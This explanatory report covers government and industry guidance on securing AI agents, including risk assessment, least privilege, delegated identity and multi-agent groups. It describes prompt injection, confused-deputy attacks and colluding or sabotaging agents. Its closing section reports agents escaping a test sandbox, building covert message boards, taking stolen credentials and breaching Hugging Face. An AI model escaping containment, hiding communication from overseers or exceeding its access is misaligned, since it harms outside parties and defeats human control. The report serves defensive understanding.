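The governments recommend much the same safeguards. They differ most on which tasks an agent should do at all, and the five countries' advice on this would rule out much of what developers sell.

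### Singapore's framework

IMDA, the regulator that wrote the framework, asks organisations to assess and limit the risks first, make people accountable, add technical controls, and prepare the staff and customers who will use the agent.

The assessment covers how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The harm is greater if the agent handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. Failure is more likely if the agent chooses its own steps, faces a complex task or reads material from outside. The invoice agent has a fairly simple task, but it reads strangers' emails and sends money that is hard to recover. IMDA adds that an ordinary program with fixed steps suits some jobs better. If every supplier sent invoices in one electronic format, the furniture maker might not need an agent.

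In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells agents for office work, turned such an assessment into rules for an agent that handles its own staff's IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees.

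The scores depend heavily on who gives them. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, but an impostor who obtains one could read the victim's files before anyone reverses it.

IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software over instructions in the prompt. The same idea can improve accuracy. Cyber Sierra, a compliance company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires, and found that it sometimes relied on expired documents. The team reorganised the source files by version and expiry date so that the agent would draw only on current ones.

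Under IMDA's guidance, an organisation's senior managers set the permitted uses, product teams test and monitor the agent, security teams set baseline protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. IMDA also tells deployers to ask vendors for features such as tool-call logs and narrowly scoped access keys. If a vendor can't provide them, the deployer should look elsewhere or give the agent less access. Staufer and colleagues' findings suggest that buyers will often struggle to get information about these features.

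IMDA suggests detecting rubber-stamping by tracking how often people reject an agent's requests and how quickly they answer. A low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, so the furniture maker would learn more by occasionally inserting a fake payment request that should be rejected, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its experiment.

CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) supplements the agency's 2024 guidelines for the owners of AI systems. IMDA, which had already referred readers to a draft, recommends the document for two methods. Threat modelling means working out in advance, step by step, how an attacker could compromise the system. Taint tracing means mapping every route that untrusted data can take through the system. In the invoice agent, text from an attachment goes to the model and may end up in a payment request, or in a note that the agent stores and reads again the next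 week. A check on payments alone would miss the second route.

### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario.

Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. In the scenario, a company gives its procurement agent wide access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's power to approve payments (a case of the "confused deputy"). The records look normal because every action appears under the agent's name.

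Design and configuration risks come from how a system is built and configured. For example, a customer support agent checks its permissions when it starts up and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who controls its scheduling tool can keep using the old permissions and move on to the agents that handle refunds.

The third group, behaviour risks, covers agents that act in ways their owners didn't expect. For example, someone outside the IT team asks a software update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which are security records, because it has permission to. Even without an attacker, an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

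Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes several agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded. One then invents an answer, and others accept it as true. Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If several agents were involved in a wrong payment, their separate logs may not show which of them caused the error.

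These groups overlap a good deal. Overly broad access is part of the first three scenarios, which helps explain why the agencies emphasize least privilege so much. The agencies don't estimate how often any of the five occurs.

### Advice from design to operation

The agencies' advice covers an agent's design, development, deployment and daily operation. The advice on the first two stages is mainly for developers, and the advice on the last two is for vendors and the organisations that run agents.

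During design, developers should decide where people can watch, interrupt, approve or reverse the agent's work. They should give separate functions to separate agents, with firm boundaries between them, and avoid relying on any single safeguard. For the furniture maker, one agent could read invoices and another could prepare payments.

The agencies recommend red teaming during development, in which testers attack the system to find its faults. They also recommend testing an agent at different levels of autonomy and in different environments, partly because models may behave differently when they are under evaluation. Agents should use only approved versions of approved tools. Tool descriptions should avoid persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A dishonest vendor could exploit this by describing its payment tool as the fastest and safest.

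When deploying an agent, an organisation should model the likely threats, write down who is responsible for the risk, and give the agent little access at first. The agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. It should not be able to alter its own logs, so that it can't erase the evidence if it is hijacked.

Once the agent is running, the organisation should monitor it, check important outputs against several sources, and require human approval for high-impact actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. This is stricter than some developers' practice. OpenAI, for example, set the boundaries for its browser agent Operator, but relied on training for the agent to recognise when it should ask.

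This advice contains dozens of recommendations in no order of priority, and few small companies could follow them all. The furniture maker could reasonably start with the agent's access to the bank, since a failure there would cost the most.

### Comparing the documents

Before either government document came out, OWASP (2025) had published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of the main security risks of agents. It based the entries on real incidents. The first risk is goal hijacking. OWASP cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The second is tool misuse, and the third is the misuse of identities and privileges, for example through leaked credentials. Auth0, which sells login software, describes the last four as insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, agents that exploit people's trust, and "rogue agents" that depart from their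 intended role.

OWASP's main remedies, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, are operational constraints, strict input checks, least privilege and human oversight. OWASP organises its list by risk, so the table pairs each practice with the OWASP risk it mainly limits.

| Practice | Singapore (IMDA) | Five countries (Australian Signals Directorate and partners) | OWASP risk it mainly limits | Developers |
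|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the tools and data the task needs, normally for a limited time | Only the access the task needs, checked again at each request | Misuse of identities and privileges | Anthropic urges customers to think hard about the tools, data and permissions they grant |
| Tool allowlist | Trusted tool servers only | Approved tools and versions, verified regularly | Tool misuse | Google, in tests with Singapore's agencies, identified website allowlists as one remedy |
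| Isolation | Closed environments, especially for running code | Separate zones for high-risk agents | Cascading failures | OpenAI runs Codex in a sandbox; Anthropic offers one in Claude Code |
| Logging | Records that nobody can delete, with priority for high-risk actions | All operations, including internal reasoning | Rogue agents | OpenAI proposed a ledger of actions |
| Staged rollout | Widen by user, tool and system | Widen by access and autonomy | Several, by limiting early exposure | Anthropic's settings let users free one kind of action at a time |
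| Testing | Whole workflows, many times over | Red teaming, at several levels of autonomy | Goal hijacking | OpenAI advised testing the whole agent in near-real conditions; Microsoft offers evaluators for agents |
| Stop and rollback | Take the agent offline and use a fallback | Interrupt it during a task; return to an earlier version | Rogue agents | OpenAI wanted users to be able to stop one kind of action or the whole run |
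| Named responsible person | A user, a department or a supervising agent | An owner of the risk, defined in policy | None directly | OpenAI wanted a person or company accountable for every uncompensated direct harm |

The institutions agree most strongly on least privilege, isolation, logging and testing. Their agreement is not fully independent, because they draw on one another's work. IMDA cites OWASP, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and collected comments from more than 60 companies. The five countries' agencies recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling. If OWASP had overlooked an important risk, the others might well have overlooked it too.

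Companies may also apply an agreed practice differently. One of IMDA's case studies describes Stability Solutions, whose 26 internal agents have access to as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams. Its agent for outsiders uses only a selected set of data, and employees vet messages before they reach it. The wide internal access is hard to reconcile with IMDA's own advice on least privilege. An internal agent may still read a malicious email, and one with this much access could then reveal almost anything the company knows.

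An allowlist can also permit actions that nobody meant to approve. Tencent's coding agent lets a developer approve a type of command in advance, such as one that fetches a web page. A later command may begin the same way but also write an unexpected file, so Tencent checks approved commands again and asks the developer about suspicious ones. The five countries' advice to approve particular versions of a tool addresses a similar problem, since a safe tool can change after it is approved.

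The documents are vaguest about who is responsible. IMDA wants every agent tied to an accountable party, but accepts a department or even another agent in that role. The five countries ask for "risk ownership" without requiring a named individual. If the furniture maker writes "Accounts" in its register, no particular person has to check the agent. Naming a person would solve this, provided that person also has the authority to turn the agent off.

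### How staged rollout and rollback work

In a staged rollout, an organisation first deploys an agent with few users, tools or permissions, and adds more as it gains evidence that the agent works. Testing can't find every fault, and a fault that appears early in the rollout affects fewer people and systems.

IMDA describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents this way. In October 2025 GovTech gave its own staff two agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, and it added Claude Code in April 2026. At first the agents could use only their built-in tools, on systems that were not critical and held less data. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, prepared a list of approved outside tools and had testers attack its protections. The second phase, which was starting when IMDA published the case, extends access to other government agencies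 and then to contractors. Frequent approval requests burdened staff, so GovTech let them use sandboxes in which agents can run some commands without asking. The case study is an example of how to stage a rollout, but it gives no count of faults in either phase, so readers can't tell from it how much harm staging prevents.

The furniture maker could start by having the agent match invoices to orders while the clerk makes every payment herself. Next, the agent could prepare payments for her to release. After that, it could pay bills under €200 to ten long-standing suppliers without asking. Relaxing one limit at a time helps the company trace a new fault to the latest change.

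The difficult decision is when to move on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using continuous evaluation to decide, but neither they nor IMDA suggest an error rate or a minimum period. If the agent prepares 300 payments without a mistake, and mistakes are independent, the furniture maker can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1% (0.99^300 is about 0.05). At eight payments a day, 300 payments take seven and a half working weeks.

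Such a record is little evidence of how the agent would handle an attack, though. The agent may have handled 300 honest invoices correctly and still follow the first one with a planted instruction. The furniture maker would have to test the agent with malicious invoices of its own before relaxing a limit. The record also becomes less reliable whenever the agent changes. IMDA suggests a light review for a small change to the prompt and perhaps a full one for a new model. The furniture maker might have to require the clerk's approval again for a few weeks after each model update.

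The agencies recommend several ways to go back when something fails, including restoring an earlier version of the agent that behaved well. Suppose an update makes the agent treat credit notes as bills. The company would restore the old model, instructions and tools together, since any of them could be the cause. It might also have to restore the agent's memory, because an older model would still read any false account number the agent had stored. If the company rents the model, it may be unable to restore an old version that the developer has withdrawn.

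Another way is to reduce the agent's access or autonomy. This is often faster, because the furniture maker can require the clerk's approval again the same afternoon without finding the fault first. Neither step recovers money that has already left the account, so the agencies also want people to be able to reverse an agent's actions wherever possible.

All this requires someone who can take over the work. IMDA warns that as agents do more, employees may lose basic skills and not know how to carry out important processes by hand when an agent fails. After two years of automatic payments, the clerk may have left, and her successor may never have matched an invoice to an order. The furniture maker could prevent this by having a person process the invoices one day a month.

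### Which tasks to give an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They argue that agents behave unpredictably and that faults can spread between connected parts. They also consider the relevant standards immature and the available tests too unreliable to show that an agent is secure. Until these improve, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They add that it might be better to reduce or abolish some repetitive work than to hand it to an agent.

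Developers sell agents for much more than this. Google's Chrome agent can make purchases if the user confirms them, and ChatGPT Agent can get as far as a checkout. Dayos's platform covers accounting, human resources and procurement. X0PA sells agents that rank job applicants.

The best argument for wider use is that risk depends on what an agent can do, and that good controls can make a sensitive task fairly safe. IMDA's example of a payroll agent from Terminal 3, a data privacy company, shows how this could work. Each month, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employees whose records the agent may use and caps the total transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside a protected area of the hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. An attacker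 who hijacked the agent therefore couldn't make it reveal salaries or exceed the cap.

This is a serious but partial answer to the agencies' concern, because a cap on the total doesn't by itself prevent the agent from dividing the money wrongly. IMDA describes the controls but doesn't report how often payments went wrong.

Supporters of wider use can also point to the benefits. Cyber Sierra says its agent reduced the time a financial institution needed to complete a questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Companies that sell agents have an interest in such figures, but a rule that excluded all sensitive work would still give up real benefits. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

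In practice, Singapore's position is closer to that of the five countries than the word "only" suggests. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with its weak default security in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. In IMDA's case study of the Singapore bank OCBC, agents draft reports on where private clients' wealth came from, but people review the drafts and make the decisions. X0PA likewise leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters.

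The five countries' text is not entirely consistent either. Its introduction limits agents to low-risk tasks, but its conclusion advises organisations to begin with such tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. It also explains how to approve high-stakes actions, with agreement from several agents as well as a person, which would be of little use if agents were never involved in them. The agencies may mean the limit to be temporary, but they don't define "low-risk" or say what evidence would justify lifting the limit.

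Read strictly, the agencies' rule would let the furniture maker's agent compare invoices with orders, if those records don't count as sensitive, but the clerk would have to make the payments. That seems too cautious for small bills. If the payment tool pays only verified accounts, and no more than €200 a day, the company knows roughly the most it could lose each day. A power station can't limit the damage from a wrong command in this way. The agencies wrote for industry as well as for governments and critical infrastructure, but their rule suits industry less well.

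### Whether ordinary cybersecurity is enough

The five countries' agencies want organisations to handle agent security within their existing cybersecurity programmes. AI systems run on software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT, so organisations can apply principles that already work, such as overlapping defences, controlled access and planned responses to incidents. The furniture maker's IT manager would add the agent to the systems she already looks after, without setting up a separate department.

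OWASP's list adds a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic describes as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach. The security company Aikido says agents need more than the usual protection because they work across many steps and systems, can be given instructions in ordinary language, combine tools while they are running, and reuse stored information between sessions. Aikido and Auth0 both sell security products, so they benefit if customers think agents need something new.

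The invoice agent shows why the argument is still sound. Suppose a planted instruction causes it to pay a genuine supplier twice. The agent uses its own credentials, an approved tool and a verified account, so the payment passes every ordinary access check. Least privilege can't remove the power to pay, because the agent needs it to do its job. The company could instead limit what the agent decides, for example by having ordinary code refuse a second payment for the same order.

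The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept much of this. They acknowledge that rules designed for people don't always work for agents, and that existing lists of threats may miss attacks unique to agents. They also say that checking each component separately is not enough, and recommend a method from safety engineering that looks for dangers in how the parts interact. They think agents belong in the cybersecurity programme, which may itself have to change. IMDA similarly says the risks are familiar from software and language models, but that agents need tailored controls.

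The difference matters most in testing. In a conventional test, a tester might log in as a junior employee, request a forbidden file and confirm that the system refuses. Knovel Engineering went further when it tested an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Its testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and asked indirect questions over several turns, such as a property employee asking about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users to see whether information had leaked.

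A test for leaks between accounts can miss an agent that shares more personal data than a task needs. Google and three Singapore agencies tested an agent that helps citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it put personal details on the form that the application didn't need, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. The agent had legitimate access to those details, and nobody had attacked it.

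## 2026: agent identity, delegated authority and groups of agents

An agent with legitimate access to a system can still use that access on behalf of the wrong person. To prevent this, the system has to identify the agent, the person who asked it to act, and the limits of that person's authority. It can't do this if the agent uses a person's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, calls this practice common and says it repeats mistakes that security staff have fought for decades.

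### What goes wrong with a borrowed login

Suppose the furniture maker's clerk gives the invoice agent her password for the accounting system. The system can't distinguish between them, so the agent can do everything she can, including open the payroll. Every payment it makes appears under her name. The company can't lock the agent out without locking her out too.

Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes an agent that reads a malicious web page and exports a customer list at two in the morning. The security log shows a legitimate employee running a legitimate export. An investigator would first suspect the employee, who couldn't easily prove that she was asleep. Banks and hospitals also need non-repudiation, which means that people can't plausibly deny a transaction they authorised. They lose this when a clerk shares her password, because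 she can then deny any transaction made with it, including her own.

Agents that run on an employee's own computer often create this problem without anyone sharing a password, because they work under the employee's account. NIST adds that such agents are hard to list in a central register and recommends running them in a sandbox or a secured scaffold.

A shared company account isn't much better. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a hurried team connecting a purchasing agent to an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy and contracts renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a routine data "fix", which the finance system approved automatically. No named person is responsible for the agent, and the auditors have to reconstruct what happened from chat records,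 fragments of prompts and tool logs.

### The confused deputy

The furniture maker could give the invoice agent its own account, with permission to pay suppliers. A warehouse trainee, who may look at purchase orders but not make payments, then tells the agent that the timber merchant is threatening to stop deliveries and asks it to pay the merchant's bill today. The agent requests the payment. The payment tool confirms that the agent may pay suppliers and sends €4,180.

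This is another case of the confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it. Unlike prompt injection, it involves no attacker or hidden text. The trainee may have meant well, and a filter for planted instructions would find nothing because his message is a genuine request from a colleague. The company could tell the model to take payment requests only from the clerk, but the model would then have to judge from a message who wrote it and what that person is allowed to do. The company's access system already has that information and can apply it with ordinary code.

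Because the agent has its own account, the log shows the agent but not the trainee. If the agent had used the clerk's login, the log would show only the clerk. An agent therefore needs both a separate identity and proof of whose authority it is using. In a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, South (2025) counts delegated authority among the basic problems the industry must solve before autonomous agents become widespread.

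### Passing on authority, step by step

The company first gives the agent its own identity. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes how a program can get one without a password. When the agent starts, it presents evidence of its code, the platform it runs on and the system that launched it. A separate service checks this evidence and issues a short-lived identity document. An impostor on another machine would struggle to produce the same evidence. The agent also needs a human owner. A commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech wants that person to sign off on what the agent can do and which systems it can access.

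The next step is to make credentials expire quickly. Many agents carry an API key, a string of characters that lets anyone who holds it use a service, often with no limit on what they can do there. NIST warns that these keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. A stolen credential is much less useful if it expires in ten minutes, and useless if the agent must also prove that the credential belongs to it by using a private key that never leaves the agent's machine.

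The clerk can then pass on part of her own authority. OAuth, the family of standards behind "log in with Google" buttons, has had a method for this since January 2020. It produces a token, a digital pass, that names both the person and the agent. For one batch of invoices, the contents might amount to this:

```
on behalf of:  clerk, accounts department
acting:        invoice agent, run 412
valid at:      payment tool only
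permits:       supplier payments, up to €5,000 in total
expires:       today, 18:00
```

If the trainee makes the request, the token names him instead. It can't include permission to pay, because he has none to pass on.

The payment tool has to check the token at every request and allow only what both the clerk and the agent may do. If the clerk leaves the company at noon, the agent's three o'clock payment should fail. The company also needs a rule for jobs that continue after the person who started them logs off. The permission could expire, pass to a colleague or require renewal.

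Finally, the system records the whole chain of delegation. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to deal with a foreign bill, and that agent calls a third at the bank. Each should receive only the authority it needs, perhaps €300 for one bill, and the record should show the clerk and all three agents. This is the least developed part of the remedy. The OAuth method can list earlier agents in a chain, but only for information, and services are not supposed to consider them when deciding on access. WorkOS, which sells login software, says that NIST considers longer chains an open question, and warns companies that depend on them to expect to do pioneering work.

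These steps rely on several standards at different stages:

| What a service needs to know | Standard | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this program what it claims to be? | SPIFFE | Available |
| Who asked, and who is acting? | OAuth token exchange | Available since 2020, but little used for agents, according to Darinor |
| Does the credential belong to the sender? | DPoP | Available |
| What exactly may the agent do? | Rich Authorization Requests | Available |
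| Does authority shrink as agents pass it on? | Transaction Tokens | In development |
| Which consumer does this agent belong to? | FIDO's work on agent credentials | Early |

A complete chain still doesn't show that the agent is doing what the clerk wanted. As a reader commented under NIST's post, an agent can switch tools or find another route to its goal after someone has authorised it, so the work can drift from its purpose even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. An injected instruction could make the invoice agent spend the clerk's whole €5,000 on bills she had meant to dispute, though the limit in the token would prevent a larger loss. Infosys also wants permissions to restrict sequences of actions. For the furniture maker, this could mean a rule that no agent may change a supplier's account number and then pay that supplier on the same day.

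### NIST's work on identity

The US government took up the subject in January 2026, when NIST asked the public for information about securing agents. NIST later launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a NIST concept paper of 5 February, consists largely of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

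The August post draws on those responses. It mainly argues that most of the tools already exist, and that companies use shared passwords and permanent keys because these are the fastest way to get an agent working. It also warns against covering the gaps with requests for human approval. Attackers already flood employees with login prompts until someone approves one. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October and set out principles for the systems that manage agents' identities. NIST also plans a practical demonstration project. A tested example would help a company like the furniture maker more than further principles, since it has no specialist to turn principles into a working system.

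In August the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents and acknowledged that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, as PYMNTS reported in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

SpruceID, a vendor of identity software, proposes giving each agent a lasting identity tied to its organisation and short-lived permissions for each task, with a chain that leads back to a legally responsible person or company. This is sensible because auditors need to follow the invoice agent from one year to the next, and short-lived permissions are of little use to a thief. It works less well when a lead agent creates dozens of helpers that each exist for a few minutes, because registering them all permanently would fill the register with agents that no longer exist.

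The first step of the remedy, giving agents their own identities, is close to settled. The five countries' cybersecurity agencies want every agent to have a distinct identity, Singapore's IMDA wants organisations to extend identity management to agents, and NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials. Google and Alibaba sell agent identity services on their cloud platforms. There is much less agreement on how authority should pass through several agents in a row.

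### Rules for tools, websites and registers

The Model Context Protocol, the common format for connecting models to tools, builds its authorisation rules on OAuth. A tool server must refuse any token meant for a different server and may not forward the token it receives to another service. Without these rules, a tool that looks up exchange rates could present the agent's token to the payment tool. An optional extension lets a company use its existing login system to control which tools an agent may reach for each employee. When a clerk leaves, the IT manager can then withdraw access from all the clerk's agents in one place.

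The protocol also lets the user supply missing information during a task, such as an order number left off an invoice. But NIST warns that the same feature could be used to ask for a password, and the agent would then be using a borrowed login again. Requesting sensitive information this way goes against the advice in the protocol's documentation.

Websites need a different kind of proof, since they usually have no account for the agent. ChatGPT Agent signs each of its web requests with a private key, and websites can check the signature against OpenAI's published public key. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, uses parts of the same signing standard to recognise signed agents. A valid signature proves which service sent the request, but not who the user is or that they wanted to make a purchase. A shop would therefore still need some evidence of delegated authority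 before accepting an expensive order.

China is planning a more centralised system than NIST's, which relies much more on standards that each organisation implements for itself. China's national technical committee for information technology standards, TC28, has begun a series called *Agent Interconnection*, which includes projects for an *Agent Identity Code* and *Agent Identity Management*. These would set common formats for registering agents and for issuing and checking their credentials. An agent's software package would have one identifier, and each running copy would have its own. If a faulty version of an invoice agent paid bills twice at thirty companies, investigators could use the package identifier to help find every copy of that version, and the copy identifier to find which copy made a particular payment. A 2026 guide from China's internet regulator also calls for a central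 registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

### When agents work in groups

A group of agents can behave in ways that none of its members would alone, even if every agent has a proper identity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that safety often doesn't carry over from the members to the group. People may be able to monitor each agent but not the group, and the group may have dangerous capabilities that no single agent has. The paper cites GTG-1002, an incident in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone had deliberately split harmful work into tasks for many agents.

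The furniture maker could meet the same problem on a small scale. Suppose one of its agents can edit supplier records but not make payments, and another can pay only the accounts in those records. Neither can redirect money by itself. But an attacker who fools the first agent can put his own account number in the records, and the second will pay it. The five countries' agencies advise giving separate functions to separate agents, but this helps only if the second agent, or the software around it, doesn't automatically trust the first one's work.

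Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and committed sabotage. According to Anthropic, agents cooperate well when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble as long-lived equals with separate goals and nobody in charge. Anthropic also warns that harmless quirks might compound. For example, one purchasing agent that orders timber a little early when stocks run low does no damage, but if a hundred furniture makers' agents did this in the same week, they could cause a shortage.

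Who can correct such a failure depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort groups of agents into three tiers by the rules their members have in common:

| Tier | Example for the furniture maker | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | Its own invoice and payment agents | Change or stop any of them |
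| Federated governance: several organisations agree on rules | A trading platform it shares with suppliers' agents | Control its own agent or leave the platform |
| Open environment: no central authority | Unknown agents that email it | Control its own agent and limit what it accepts from strangers |

In the middle tier, new failures arise because the organisations want different things. A supplier's agent might hide a delay to keep an order, and the furniture maker can't inspect that agent's logs unless the platform's rules allow it. In open environments, failures can affect whole populations of agents, and the controls depend on public infrastructure that no single company runs. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out which tier a system belongs to before choosing controls or deciding whether to deploy it. They list agent identity standards among the missing foundations.

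This adds to the earlier government guidance, which mostly covers how an organisation should manage its own agents. A small company may not notice when it changes tiers. If the furniture maker lets its invoice agent answer suppliers' emails, and some suppliers start using agents to reply, its agent will be negotiating with other companies' agents without anyone having planned it.

### A team of one thousand agents

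The largest detailed example comes from the easiest tier, in which one company runs everything. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A lead agent assigned work to the other 999, and the team finished in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher. The first such proof had taken a smaller team 11 days, with a researcher's guidance and purpose-built software.

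Each agent worked in its own virtual machine with no internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway to the model, a shared code store and a shared database. The agents used the database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Separate machines also kept the agents from competing for the same resources. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

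The experiment shows that agents can do difficult work together under strict separation. But the task suited these controls unusually well, because the agents didn't need to read strangers' emails and a proof checker could verify every step. The checker would keep mistaken or dishonest contributions out of the finished proof, and nobody has a comparable one for invoices or contract negotiations.

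Separation can also fail. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. Anthropic's team had an approved channel that people and monitors could read. Providing one may make a hidden channel less useful, but one run on a maths problem can't establish that.

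Companies with less computing power can use simpler limits. Anthropic's service for running agents limits how far agents can pass work down a chain and how many can run at once in a session. The furniture maker could let its invoice agent start three helpers but not let those helpers start their own. This would also keep the chain of authority short enough to record with existing standards.

### Identity inside a company or across the internet

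*Shaping the future of AI security*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that NIST's project begins with agents inside organisations and for now excludes external agents from untrusted sources. This is a practical place to start, because a company can decide which agents to register and which credentials to accept. But the project doesn't help the furniture maker when an unknown agent writes to say that a supplier has changed its bank account.

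astral100, in a public comment to NIST, objects that open networks have no central body to issue credentials. An agent there should be able to keep its identity when it moves to another service provider, and others should decide whether to trust it from its observed behaviour and the word of its community. A good record is useful evidence, but a patient fraudster can build one. China's planned register would give a clearer answer, at the price of giving whoever runs it the power to exclude agents.

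Neither may be necessary between companies that already know each other. The timber merchant could vouch for its own agent much as it proves that its website belongs to it. A stranger's agent is harder to verify, but the furniture maker can still refuse to change any bank details until the clerk has phoned the supplier.

### Privacy against traceability

People also disagree about how much an agent's identity should reveal about its user. Writing for Persona, a company that sells identity checks, Wilkinson argues in *Our comments to NIST* (2026) that agent security should start by verifying the human. Persona would profit from such a rule, but the argument has some force, because an agent's credential does little to help a fraud victim if nobody knows who was behind the agent. In 2024, Chan and colleagues, who were worried about privacy, argued that naming the user may be appropriate only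 when the stakes are high.

Companies can avoid much of this conflict by telling each party only what it needs to know. A supplier must know that the agent may pay on behalf of the furniture maker, but not which clerk started the agent. The furniture maker keeps her name in its own records and gives it to investigators if a payment is fraudulent. A private person who uses an agent to buy medicine has no employer to do this, so the agent's provider would probably hold the link to her name, along with a record of everything else her agent had done.

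### Whether websites may refuse agents

Once agents identify themselves, websites can block them. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose agent shopped using customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as a person browsing. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user should have the same access as the user.

Perplexity's argument is attractive because the customer could have made all of those clicks herself. A shop might also block agents for reasons that don't serve her, such as their ability to compare prices quickly. But an agent, unlike a customer, can be hijacked by text on a page and can visit thousands of pages an hour, and the shop may have to refund purchases that the customer never wanted. NIST acknowledges that businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents, and may struggle to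 tell them from people when users share their passwords.

Blocking every agent that identifies itself would give developers a reason to stop signing requests if unsigned ones pass as human. NIST makes a related point about consumers, who will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

Chan and colleagues' suggestion of slowing down unidentified agents without refusing them would suit a shop's public catalogue, where an unwanted visit does little harm. A bank has much better grounds for refusing an agent that can't show who authorised it, because transfers are hard to recover. But the bank should then offer customers a proper way to authorise an agent, or many of them will just give it their password.

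## July to October 2026: agents that acted outside their test environments

Access rules work only if an agent can't get around the software that enforces them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked outside companies during tests, and in October it reported that Claude had submitted forms on real websites when it should not have. The Hugging Face attack is a clear example of what NIST, NSA and CISA call a "control incident", because nobody had instructed the agents to carry it out and they breached the limits OpenAI had set.

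### How the attack on Hugging Face developed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI left out the safeguards used in its products so that the results would reflect the models' full ability.

OpenAI's technical report traces the incident back to May. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it used an internal store of software packages, shared by many agents, to leave a note asking for the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board.

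OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the store out of service, and OpenAI then found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI replaced the store with a clean copy and resumed testing on 7 July. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The senior staff responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the message board, and on 8 July agents built another one by a different method.

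The agents also found a new route to the internet, where they collected login credentials that people had accidentally exposed. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

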